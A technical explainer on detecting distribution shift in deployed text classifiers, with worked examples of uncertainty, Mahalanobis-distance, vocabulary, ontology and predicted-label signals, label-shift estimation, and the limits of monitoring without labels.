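# Detecting distribution shift in deployed text classifiers with uncertainty, feature-space, vocabulary and label signals

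## Why a text classifier loses accuracy after deployment

A text classifier assigns a document one or more labels from a fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam", the possible languages of a web page, or the subject areas a law can cover. It is usually trained on documents that people have labelled, then run on documents that arrive later. Distribution shift is any difference between the training documents and the later ones. It often lowers the classifier's accuracy, and the loss is hard to see because nobody has yet labelled the new documents. Practitioners therefore look for indirect signs of a problem in the documents and in the classifier's outputs.

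### Outputs, embeddings and missing labels

Most classifiers compute probabilities and then use them to choose a label. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a short film review with six features, including the number of words from a positive list (three) and from a negative list (two). The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight learned in training (2.5 for the positive count, −5.0 for the negative count), then adds the results and a constant to get z = 0.833. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z to a number between 0 and 1, in this case a 0.70 probability that the review is positive. Since 0.70 exceeds 0.5, the classifier labels the review "positive". The weights stay fixed after training, even if the language of film reviews changes.

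A single-label classifier assigns its classes probabilities that sum to 1 and returns the most probable class. A multi-label classifier computes a separate probability for each label, so a document can receive several labels or none. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2025) points out that the correct number of labels for a document is not known in advance, so the classifier assigns every label whose probability reaches a threshold. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (Liu, Han and Huang, 2026) used a threshold of 0.5 to sort European Union laws into 21 subject areas. A law receives no label if none of the areas reaches 0.5.

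Most current classifiers learn their features instead of relying on hand-picked ones. A neural network converts the document into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in RoBERTa, a widely used language model from 2019), and a final layer computes the label probabilities from that list. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) gets a document's embedding by averaging the vectors of all its tokens, the words and word fragments into which the model splits text. Similar documents tend to have nearby embeddings, so distance can measure how unfamiliar a document is.

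True labels arrive late for reasons largely unrelated to the classifier. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, and a loan default comes months after the lending decision (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, 2026). In healthcare, labels are expensive or require human work, and some concern events that have not happened yet (*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, 2025).

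Engineers watch the inputs instead, but they cannot tell from a change in the inputs alone what effect it will have. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music-streaming service whose records show a drop in user activity. If people really are listening less, more of them will cancel. If a failed database join has filled the activity counts with zeros, the true risk of cancellation is unchanged and the classifier is working from bad data. The recorded activity can look the same in both cases.

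Text also changes when no pipeline has broken. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found that document length, topics, parts of speech and average embeddings all drifted from their early values in three large collections of web text that begin in 2013. They then trained a separate language model on each year's text and tested it on the other years. Prediction error grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test text. It grew faster when models were tested on later text than on earlier text, and deployed classifiers always work on text later than their training data. Some of the change comes from how the text was collected rather than how people wrote, because the sharpest change in topics came in 2017, when the web crawl behind all three collections widened its coverage.

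### Kinds of shift

Let X stand for a text and Y for its right label. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, use three standard definitions.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, while P(Y | X), which gives the right label for a given text, stays fixed. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) gives the example of a detector of AI-written text trained on data from 2010. People's writing changed over the following decade, and the detector did worse on human writing from 2020 than on human writing from 2010, even though "human" was still the right label.

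Label shift is a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels. Suppose machine-learning papers grow from a tenth to a third of submissions to arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Each paper may read much as before, but a classifier tuned to the old proportions will now assign the machine-learning label too rarely.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), which means the correct label for the same text changes. Chang and colleagues give the example "That salamander is sick!", which can describe an ill animal or an impressive one. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Lukes and Søgaard (2018) found that words change polarity over time and that sentiment classifiers trained on older data perform worse as a result. Labels can also change when the labeling scheme does. To rebuild an older test set of arXiv titles, Thomas and colleagues had to convert the current code for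 numerical analysis, math.NA, back to cs.NA. A title correctly labeled cs.NA under the old scheme would be mislabeled under the new one.

These shifts usually occur together. When the mix of subjects on arXiv changes, word frequencies change too, so label shift also changes the distribution of inputs.

Shifts can also be classified by which features of the text change. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes background features, whose distribution is the same for every label, from semantic features, whose distribution depends on the label. Going from film reviews on IMDB to book reviews on GoodReads is a background shift because "book" replaces "movie" while "best" and "beautifully" still indicate praise. A semantic shift occurs when a customer asks a flight-booking system for meal vouchers and the system has no class for that request, so every label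 it can return is wrong. Studies of word meaning use "semantic shift" in another sense, as when *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) applies it to "corona" and "vaccine", whose contexts changed radically in 2020. Such a change is a concept shift if it alters the correct label.

### Three tasks that look alike

A monitor can try to detect whether a document comes from a different distribution than the training data (shift detection), whether the classifier misclassified it (error detection), or whether accuracy over a batch has fallen (accuracy monitoring). *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) explains why a monitor that succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at another.

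In one example, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9% as test photographs were brightened step by step. The labels show which images the classifier got wrong, but there is no clear step at which the images stopped belonging to the original distribution. Shift and error also differ in text. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts*, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews was right on 93.8% of other film reviews and 94.4% of business reviews. A perfect shift detector would have rejected all the business reviews, nearly all of them needlessly, and accepted the 6.2% of film reviews that the classifier got wrong.

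Accuracy is measured over a set of documents, so a single document cannot show whether it has fallen. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that degrades performance excessively compared with the conditions before deployment. Tests that only compare input distributions also raise alarms over harmless shifts, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that these alarms lead to unnecessary retraining.

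The literature has often conflated shift detection with error detection. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticizes researchers for saying they aim to catch a classifier's errors and then testing their methods on shift detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts Guérin and colleagues' distinction between the two tasks and treats shift detection as at best a rough proxy for error detection.

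### The signals

Uncertainty signals come from the classifier's output probabilities, such as a low probability for the top label. Feature-space signals measure how far a document's embedding lies from those of the training data. Vocabulary signals rise when a document contains words that were rare in training, and ontology signals rise when it contains concepts, drawn from a curated thesaurus, that were rare in training. Predicted-label signals compare the classifier's current mix of output labels with its earlier mix.

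Uncertainty, feature-space, vocabulary and label signals only indirectly measure whether data comes from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains this for the first two. Uncertainty reflects the choice among known labels, so a classifier of cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with high confidence. Feature-space distance depends on features that training selected for telling the known labels apart, which may not distinguish inputs from another distribution.

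The phrase "label-based" can refer to two different signals. In the study by Liu and colleagues, EuroVoc, the European Union's official thesaurus, supplies both the 21 subject areas that serve as labels and the concepts used to compute their ontology signal from the text of each law. A detector that scores rare EuroVoc concepts in a document is label-based because it uses the vocabulary that defines the labels, and it needs no classifier. A detector that tracks how often the classifier outputs each of the 21 areas is label-based because it uses the classifier's predictions, without examining the document itself.

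### Measures

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two misclassified documents score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correctly classified ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The misclassified document has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Assigning scores at random gives an expected AUROC of 0.5. The positive case can be a shifted document or a misclassified one, depending on the task, and the same detector can have very different AUROCs for the two.

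AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, but a working detector needs one. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 ordinary documents and 100 shifted ones, and the threshold that catches 95 of the shifted documents also flags 300 ordinary ones. Its false alarm rate at 95% recall is then 30%. The detector flags 395 of the 1,100 documents, a flagged share of 36%, and about three in four of those flags are false. Some designs fix the flagged share in advance. Liu and colleagues select the 10% of later documents with the highest feature-space scores and the 10% with the highest ontology scores, so those two shares would each be 10% even if nothing had shifted.

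A signal that identifies which individual predictions are wrong can still give a poor estimate of accuracy across a whole dataset. Chang and colleagues trained a classifier on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 84.1% when they tested it on fiction. Embedding distance better identified which individual answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.702 against 0.532 for a combination of vocabulary, grammar and word-meaning measures. But its estimate of accuracy on the whole fiction set was off by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the combination.

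Many studies report a classifier's F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and recall (the share of right labels that the classifier assigns). Suppose 90 documents carry a common label and 10 carry a rare one. The classifier assigns the common label 90 times, 81 of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.9. It assigns the rare label 10 times, 3 of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.3. Macro-F1 averages the two scores equally and gives 0.6. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions and gives 0.84, which mostly hides the poor performance on the rare label. The choice matters under shift because Stepanova and Ross (2023), as reported in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, found that performance losses on later data fall disproportionately on minority classes.

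### How fast performance falls

*Drift Happens* compares architectures on the same dated texts. For arXiv, Holzinger and Colletti kept seven subject categories, trained each model on all papers up to a given year from 2000 onwards, and tested it on every later year. They scored the models by macro AUC rather than accuracy. Macro AUC is the average of the seven categories' AUROCs, which here measure how well the classifier itself ranks papers. For Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, the models predicted a star rating from one to five. This is regression rather than classification, and the score is squared error, averaged with equal weight on each rating level.

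Four of the five model families took stored RoBERTa embeddings as input. Feed-forward networks average the embeddings and ignore word order, convolutional networks process short runs of words, recurrent networks process the text token by token, and transformers relate all the tokens to one another. The fifth family consists of complete pretrained encoders, unchanged except for a small trained output layer.

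| Architecture | arXiv: loss in macro AUC (points) | Amazon: rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 2.7–3.4 | 0.075–0.089 |
| Convolutional | 2.7–3.4 | 0.078–0.114 |
| Recurrent | 2.9–3.2 | 0.106–0.128 |
| Transformer | 2.8–3.1 | 0.090–0.094 |
| Frozen pretrained encoders | 2.5–7.3 | 0.043–0.099 |

On arXiv, the four trained families started with similar scores, between about 97.2% and 98.1%, and lost nearly the same amount. Only two frozen encoders, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, stood out, with losses of 6.5 and 7.3 points. The training cut-off made more difference than the choice among the trained families. Models whose training data ended in 2000 lost between 2.9 and 5.4 points on average, depending on the family. Those whose data ended in 2016 lost between 2.2 and 2.8, but were tested on fewer later years.

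Holzinger and Colletti conclude that, on Amazon, the models that fit the training reviews most closely lose the most accuracy. The recurrent networks follow this pattern, but the transformers fit the reviews about as well and lost clearly less, so the rule is loose. Robustness on one task also doesn't predict robustness on another. DeBERTa-v3 was the most robust model on Amazon but the second least robust on arXiv.

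A system actually built in 2000 would probably lose more accuracy than the arXiv results show. RoBERTa appeared in 2019, so even the classifier with the earliest cut-off used embeddings shaped by nearly two decades of later writing.

Liu and colleagues measured much steeper falls. When their classifier sorted computer-science abstracts from arXiv into 30 categories, its micro-F1 fell from 62.4 in the source period to 45.9 in the target period, and its macro-F1 fell from 43.7 to 34.9. On European Union laws, micro-F1 fell from 81.1 to 64.5 and macro-F1 from 67.0 to 46.8. A classifier trained on laws from the target period reached a macro-F1 of 71.7 on the later laws, so they were no harder to classify than the earlier ones.

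Different label sets and periods explain some of the gap between a three-point loss and a sixteen-point loss. The different measures may explain more. If all the probabilities for a label fall together, the ranking of documents and the AUROC stay the same, but fewer documents pass the 0.5 threshold and F1 drops. The results for the laws fit this explanation. Precision fell from 86.1% to 79.7%, but recall fell further, from 80.4% to 56.9%, so the classifier's main error on the later laws was missing labels it should have assigned.

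## How each kind of detector computes its score

Four of the five signals score each document separately. The predicted-label signal scores batches of documents, because a single label cannot reveal a change in the mix of labels.

| Signal | Needs | Extra work | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The classifier's probabilities | Almost none | One document |
| Feature-space | Embeddings of the new and the training documents | Distance calculations | One document |
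| Vocabulary | Word counts from the training documents | Tagging and looking up words | One document |
| Ontology | A thesaurus, and concept counts from the training documents | Finding the concepts in the text | One document |
| Predicted-label | Predicted labels for a batch, and a reference mix | Counting | A batch |

### Uncertainty

A single-label classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The simplest uncertainty signal is 1 minus the largest probability, which is 0.33 in this example. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) uses this signal as a baseline for detecting requests that a dialogue system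 cannot handle.

Classifiers are often overconfident, so some detectors first divide the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 2 lowers the top probability in the example to 0.51 and raises the score to 0.49. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) fits the temperature on labelled documents from the original distribution.

Entropy uses the probabilities of all the labels: H = −Σ p ln p. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04. The top probability is the same in both cases, but the remaining probability is more spread out in the second. The maximum entropy for K labels is ln K, so dividing by ln K gives a score between 0 and 1. Saeed and colleagues combine this normalized entropy with the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities and the number of options. The number matters because a top probability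 of 0.5 shows no preference between two options but a strong preference among 77.

Their classifier is a language model that chooses from a numbered list, which makes two more signals available. One is the share of the model's probability that falls on valid option numbers. If that share is low, the model's most likely reply may not be a valid option. The other compares the probabilities before and after rotating the order of the options, which requires running the model twice.

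For multi-label classifiers, Liu and colleagues treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and average the entropy of those questions over all L labels:

H(x) = −(1/L) Σ [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

A label's entropy is highest, 0.69, when its probability is 0.5, and zero when its probability is 0 or 1. The detector flags a document if its top probability is below 0.5 and its mean entropy is above 0.25. If three labels have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, their entropies are 0.69, 0.61 and 0.33, with a mean of 0.54, so the detector flags the document. If the classifier instead gives 0.97 to a wrong label and 0.02 and 0.01 to the others, the mean entropy is only 0.10. Neither condition is met, so the detector misses the error.

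The cut-off of 0.5 is also the classifier's threshold for assigning a label, so the rule can flag only documents to which the classifier assigns no label. Every law in the European Union collection has at least one subject area, so every flagged law is misclassified. If a law has three areas and the classifier finds only one, the rule never flags it, however unsure the classifier was about the other two.

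The entropy condition also depends on the number of labels. Suppose the classifier gives a law a probability of 0.45 for one area and 0.02 for each of the other 20. It assigns no label, but the mean entropy is only 0.13 because the 20 confident rejections lower the average. The rule doesn't flag this law, although it would flag a document with the same top probability and two other doubtful labels. Liu and colleagues used an entropy threshold of 0.25 for tasks with 21, 30 and 50 labels.

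Liu and colleagues fixed both thresholds in advance, so the flagged share can rise or fall with the data. Saeed and colleagues choose a threshold using labelled calibration documents and a procedure called Learn-then-Test. The procedure starts with the strictest candidate threshold and counts the errors among the calibration documents that the classifier would still answer. It uses that count to compute a 90% upper confidence limit on the true error rate. If the limit is below the target, the procedure tries the next, looser candidate. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. With 200 answered documents and a target of 5%, a threshold passes with five errors and fails with six. The guarantee covers only documents from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it no longer holds when the data shift.

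### Feature space

Straight-line (Euclidean) distance treats every direction in the embedding space alike. Mahalanobis distance compares each deviation with how much the training documents themselves vary in that direction:

d(x) = √[(E(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (E(x) − μ)]

E(x) is the document's embedding and μ is the mean training embedding. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each number in the embedding and how much each pair of numbers varies together.

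For example, if training embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean to the point (2, 1) is 2²/4 + 1²/0.25 = 5, so the distance is 2.24. For (3, 0), the squared distance is 3²/4 = 2.25, so the distance is 1.5. The point (3, 0) is farther from the mean in a straight line (3 against 2.24), but its Mahalanobis distance is smaller because training documents vary widely in the first coordinate and are rarely as far as 1 from the mean in the second.

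Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation. Suppose both numbers have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because the second point breaks the usual pattern. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the poor results of Euclidean distance to the fact that it doesn't account for such correlations.

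Liu and colleagues use this single-mean version and rescale it so that the nearest training document scores 0 and the farthest scores 1. They clip scores outside that range, so every document beyond the farthest training document also scores 1.

The other common version uses one mean per class. It works in three steps:

1. Average the training embeddings of each class to get its mean.
2. Subtract from every training embedding the mean of its own class, and compute one shared covariance matrix from the differences.
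3. Measure the new document's distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

The single-mean distance and the distance to the nearest class mean can rank documents differently. Suppose the embedding is a single number and two equally common classes have means −3 and 3, each with variance 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 10. A document at 0 is typical of neither class, with a class distance of 3, but its single-mean distance is 0, the lowest possible score. A document at 4 is fairly typical of the second class, with a class distance of 1, but its single-mean distance is 1.26. The single-mean distance therefore ranks the document at 4 as more unusual than the one at 0, while the class distance ranks them the other way round.

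The single mean needs no class labels, so it also suits multi-label tasks. Podolskiy and colleagues found that its performance drops less when training data are scarce.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) explains why the class version can fail when new documents differ only slightly from the training data. The squared distance is the sum, over independent directions, of the squared deviation divided by the variance. Suppose the embedding of the document at 0 in the earlier example has 767 more numbers, which have the same distribution in every class and in the new data. If that distribution is normal, together they add about 767 to any document's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 39. The one informative number adds only 9, which is too small to detect against that variation.

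Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the squared single-mean distance from the squared distance to each class and keeps the smallest result. The 767 uninformative directions add the same amount to both squared distances, so they cancel. The document at 0 scores 9 − 0 = 9, while a document at the centre of a class scores 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. In a simulation of this kind by Ren and colleagues, the method raised AUROC from 0.83 to 1.

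Another variant, partial Mahalanobis distance, leaves out some directions, but which ones to leave out depends on the model. Ren and colleagues found that shifted inputs to an image classifier stood out in the 120 directions of greatest variance. Podolskiy and colleagues found the reverse in a RoBERTa classifier they trained on 150 types of request. With directions ranked by variance, requests outside those types stood out in the directions after the 150th, where ordinary requests hardly vary.

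Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the new embedding to the k-th closest training embedding or, in some versions, the average distance to the k closest. It doesn't require means, covariances or class labels. The document at 0 scores high because few training documents lie near it. Saeed and colleagues compute the embedding from the input text alone, without the list of options, so rewording an option does not change the distance.

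Cosine distance depends on the angle between two embeddings. Chang and colleagues average this distance from a new document to every training document. The result is closer to a single-mean score than to a nearest-neighbour score, because if every embedding has length 1, the average equals 1 minus the dot product of the new embedding and the mean training embedding. The detector can therefore store only that mean instead of the whole training set, but like any single-mean score, it can miss a document that falls between classes.

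These methods differ in how much memory and computation they need. For embeddings of 768 numbers, the covariance matrix has 589,824 entries, and scoring a document takes roughly one multiplication per entry. The matrix has an inverse only if there are more than 768 training documents. A nearest-neighbour search over 100,000 training documents stores about 77 million numbers and takes about as many multiplications for each new document, unless an approximate index shortens the search.

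All these distances require the classifier's internal embeddings. Chang and colleagues point out that a classifier behind an external interface may not provide them. A general-purpose embedding model can be used instead, but it was not trained to separate the classifier's labels.

A detector can take its threshold from the training data or from the new data. Saeed and colleagues use the distance that 95% of reference documents stay below. About 5% of ordinary documents exceed it, so a larger share among new documents is evidence of a shift. Liu and colleagues select the top 10% of new documents, so they must wait for a batch before flagging anything. They chose 10% for its effect on adaptation, in which their system retrains the classifier on old documents that resemble the flagged ones. On hospital discharge notes, macro-F1 after retraining was 49.1 when they flagged 5% for each ranking,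 53.1 at 10%, 53.7 at 20% and 53.3 at 30%. These results help show how many documents to flag for retraining, but they are weak evidence of how many have shifted.

### Words and concepts

Chang and colleagues measure unfamiliar vocabulary with the cross-entropy of a document's content words:

V(x) = −(1/n) Σ ln P(w)

Here n is the number of content words in the document, and P(w) is the frequency of word w among all content words in the training data. Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and interjections. The program spaCy tags each word's part of speech and removes very common words. The published formula omits the minus sign.

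Chang and colleagues contrast "The dog was happy" with "The beagle was ecstatic", which means nearly the same thing. If "dog" makes up one in 1,000 content words in the training data and "happy" one in 2,000, the first sentence scores (6.9 + 7.6)/2 = 7.3. If "beagle" makes up one in 100,000 and "ecstatic" one in 50,000, the second scores 11.2. The score therefore rises with unusual wording even when the meaning is familiar. Chang and colleagues want this property because language models are often sensitive to word choice. A word that never occurred in training has zero frequency, which would make the score infinite, so a detector needs a rule for unseen words.

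Two other measures detect changes that word counts miss. The grammar measure replaces each word with a part-of-speech tag and scores how surprising each tag is given the previous four, based on the training data. The word-meaning measure averages the cosine distances between a word's embedding in the new document and its embeddings in the training documents. It can detect a new use of "sick" even if the word's frequency hasn't changed.

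The ontology signal of Liu and colleagues counts concepts instead of words. For each concept c, they compute p(c), the share of training documents that contain it. A document's score is the average over its concepts:

O(x) = (1/n) Σ −ln(p(c) + ε)

In this formula, n is the number of different concepts in the document, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite for concepts absent from the training data. The yearly average score for the later laws was between 1.5 and 1.6, which is about what a law would score if each of its concepts appeared in a fifth of the training laws.

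The choice of ε has a large effect on a document's score and can change its rank. Suppose a document contains three concepts with frequencies of 0.20, 0.05 and zero. With ε = 10⁻⁶, they contribute 1.6, 3.0 and 13.8, and the score is 6.1. With ε = 10⁻³, the unseen concept contributes only 6.9 and the score is 3.8. A second document, whose concepts all have a frequency of 0.01, scores 4.6 with the smaller ε and 4.5 with the larger one, so it ranks below the first document in one case and above it in the other. The choice of ε therefore affects which documents reach the top 10%. Liu and colleagues do not report the value they used.

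Because the score is an average, the detector can miss new concepts in long documents. With ε = 10⁻⁶, one unseen concept adds 4.6 to the score of a document with three concepts but less than 0.5 to that of a document with 30.

If the detector finds no concept, the formula divides by zero. Liu and colleagues give no rule for this case. A score of 0 would treat the document as completely familiar, because a document scores about 0 when all its concepts occur in every training document. The maximum score would flag every short text that contains no thesaurus term. The detector could also return no score and rely on another signal.

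The concepts come from a different resource in each field:

- **MeSH**, the Medical Subject Headings, is a hierarchical vocabulary from the US National Library of Medicine for indexing biomedical literature.
- **EuroVoc** divides its 21 subject areas into 127 subdomains and lists a preferred term for each concept, along with alternative terms.
- **The Computer Science Ontology** has about 14,000 research topics and 162,000 relationships between them. Unlike the other two, it was generated automatically, from scientific publications.

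An ontology-based detector uses a thesaurus that groups synonyms, so it treats "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as one concept. Switching between synonyms therefore raises the vocabulary score but doesn't change the ontology score. However, someone must maintain the thesaurus, and many fields don't have one.

A test may also use a newer thesaurus than a live detector would have had. Liu and colleagues trained their classifier on laws from 1958 to 1985, but the EuroVoc edition they list dates from July 2025, so it can include concepts that became common in law long after 1985. A live detector can use only the thesaurus available when it runs, and terms too new to be in it add nothing to the score. The ontology signal may therefore miss the newest terms, which the vocabulary signal would count as unseen words.

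Both signals depend only on the text and the training data, so one detector can serve several classifiers, including those whose outputs are all that is available. For the same reason, neither score measures whether a given classifier can handle the unfamiliar words. Liu and colleagues set the ontology threshold by rank, again at the top 10%, and pass on every document that at least one of their three detectors flags.

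### Predicted labels

The simplest test uses the chi-squared statistic, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the label counts. Suppose a classifier has been assigning three labels in proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%, so that 50 documents should give counts of 30, 15 and 5. If a new batch of 50 gives counts of 20, 17 and 13, the statistic is 3.3 + 0.3 + 12.8 = 16.4. With three labels, it exceeds 6.0 by chance in only 5% of batches, so this batch would raise an alarm.

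That threshold is valid for a single test. A monitor that tests batch after batch has many chances to raise a false alarm, so Saeed and colleagues set the alarm level for their 50-document windows by simulating streams without shift. The usual chi-squared threshold is also unreliable when batches are small and there are many labels. With 50 documents and 30 labels, for example, the expected count per label averages less than 2, which is too low. Multi-label output needs a separate test for each label, since one document can add to several counts.

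If the classifier outputs probabilities, a monitor can compare their whole distribution instead of the counts of predicted labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Comparing one-dimensional outputs is much easier than comparing inputs with hundreds of dimensions.

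Estimating a change in true labels from a change in predicted labels requires correcting for the classifier's errors. Suppose a company uses a classifier to flag complaints among customer messages. On held-out messages with known labels, it flags 90% of complaints and 20% of other messages. This month it flags 41% of all messages. If π is the true share of complaints, the classifier should flag 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) of messages. Setting this equal to 0.41 gives π = (0.41 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.30, or 30% of messages.

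Lipton and colleagues call the general method black-box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. The confusion matrix C records how often each predicted label occurs together with each true label in held-out data from the source period. If complaints used to make up 10% of messages, its entries are as follows:

| | True complaint | Other message |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted complaint | 0.09 | 0.18 |
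| Predicted other | 0.01 | 0.72 |

Let w be the list of each label's new share divided by its old share, and μ the list of predicted shares in the new batch. Then μ = Cw, so multiplying μ by the inverse of C gives w. In the example, μ is (0.41, 0.59) and w is (3, 0.78), so complaints are three times as common as before and other messages are about four-fifths as common.

The ratios can also correct individual predictions. A message with a 40% probability of being a complaint under the old mix has odds of 0.67. Multiplying those odds by 3/0.78 gives 2.57, or a probability of 72%, provided the original probability was accurate. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier, weighting each training example by the ratio for its label.

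The correction can also raise the estimated prevalence. In the paper's opening example, a classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia predicts it for about 0.1% of patients, then for 5%. If the classifier detects half of all true cases, it must originally have produced about as many false positives as misses, so its false-positive rate is about 0.05%. The formula then gives a true prevalence of 9.9%, about twice the predicted share.

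The method rests on three conditions. Documents with a given label must look the same as before, which is the assumption of pure label shift. Every label in the new data must have occurred in training, so the method cannot handle new classes. The confusion matrix must also have an inverse, which it lacks if the classifier cannot tell two labels apart. Lipton and colleagues prove that when all three hold, the predicted mix changes if and only if the true mix does. Otherwise, the predicted mix can stay the same even when the data has shifted. For example, a spam filter that misses a new kind of spam and wrongly blocks an equal number of newsletters still labels the same share of messages as spam.

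A weak classifier also makes the estimate noisy. With 1,000 messages, the predicted share of 41% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Dividing by 0.9 − 0.2 raises this to 2.2 points for the estimated share of complaints. With a true-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.5, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 16 points, which is too noisy to be useful. Lipton and colleagues' error bound likewise shrinks with more data and grows as the smallest singular value of C approaches zero. This value measures how close C is to having no inverse. Even for a perfect classifier, it equals the share of the rarest label, so rare labels remain hard to estimate.

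Noise can also produce impossible estimates. If the complaint classifier labels only 15% of messages as complaints, less than its false-positive rate, the formula gives a complaint share of −7%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero.

If a rare label is never the classifier's top choice, its row in the confusion matrix is all zeros and the matrix has no inverse. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such labels or using the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) calls the matrix built from decisions the hard confusion matrix and the one built from probabilities the soft confusion matrix. In the soft matrix, each output counts as a random label drawn from the predicted probabilities, so a label that always comes second still has a nonzero row.

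The same paper describes two alternatives. One adds a penalty for ratios far from 1, which steadies the estimate when data are scarce. The other is a maximum-likelihood method that needs no confusion matrix. It starts with the old label shares, adjusts each document's probabilities to the current shares, averages the adjusted probabilities to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. This method needs the classifier's probabilities to be accurate.

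Correcting for a shift that has not happened adds noise and can make a good classifier worse, so Lipton and colleagues recommend running a test first and correcting only if it finds a change. They also describe how to check the label-shift assumption by reweighting the training documents with the estimated ratios and comparing their features with those of the new documents. If a clear difference remains, something other than the label mix has changed. This is likely for text collected over many years, because vocabulary also changes within labels.

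A monitor can also update its evidence with each new document. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) illustrates label shift with a dengue outbreak, in which cases become more common but their symptoms stay the same. Under label shift, a document's likelihood after the change divided by its likelihood before the change is a linear function of the classifier's probability. If the share of positives rises from 10% to 30%, this ratio is 2.22A + 0.78, where A is the predicted probability of a positive. A document with A = 0.9 has a ratio of 2.78 and is evidence for the change, while one with A = 0.05 has a ratio of 0.89 and is weak evidence against it.

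The CUSUM procedure multiplies these ratios together as cases arrive, resetting the running product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Two cases in a row with A = 0.9 raise the product from 1 to 7.7. The monitor raises an alarm when the product crosses a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The new share of positives is usually unknown, so Evans and G'Sell average over a range of possible values.

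## What can be known in theory without labels

All five signals use the new texts, the classifier and the training data, but none uses the correct labels of the new texts. This limits what any of them can detect, however well it is built.

### Same texts, different meanings

Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort comments on skateboarding videos into praise and complaints. Of 1,000 comments a day, 100 contain the word "sick", and the classifier labels all 100 as complaints because the word meant "bad" in its training data. It labels 855 of the other 900 correctly.

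In world A, "sick" still means "bad", and accuracy is 95.5%. In world B, people post exactly the same comments, but "sick" now means "excellent", and accuracy is 85.5%.

A label-free detector computes its output from the comments, the classifier and the training data. These are identical in the two worlds, and so are the probabilities, embeddings, word counts and predicted labels computed from them. The detector's chance of catching the failure in world B therefore equals its chance of a false alarm in world A. If it raises false alarms on 5% of batches in world A, it catches the failure in 5% of batches in world B, even with more comments.

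Let f be the classifier and g the rule that gives the right label. The error rate on new texts is the share on which f and g differ. Unlabelled texts show how often each kind of text occurs, but they carry no information about g. In a two-label task, g could agree with f on every new text or on none, so the same texts are compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%. Any guarantee about accuracy therefore requires either an assumption that limits how g can change or some new labels.

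In practice, words rarely change meaning without other changes in the text. People who use "sick" as praise may also use other new slang, which a vocabulary signal can detect. But the detector would respond the same way if the slang arrived and "sick" kept its old meaning.

Inputs can also change visibly while accuracy holds up or improves. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 15 label-free signals on 14 shifts. In one shift, where the task was to predict people's income, accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points on the shifted data, but 12 of the 15 signals still raised an alarm on almost every batch.

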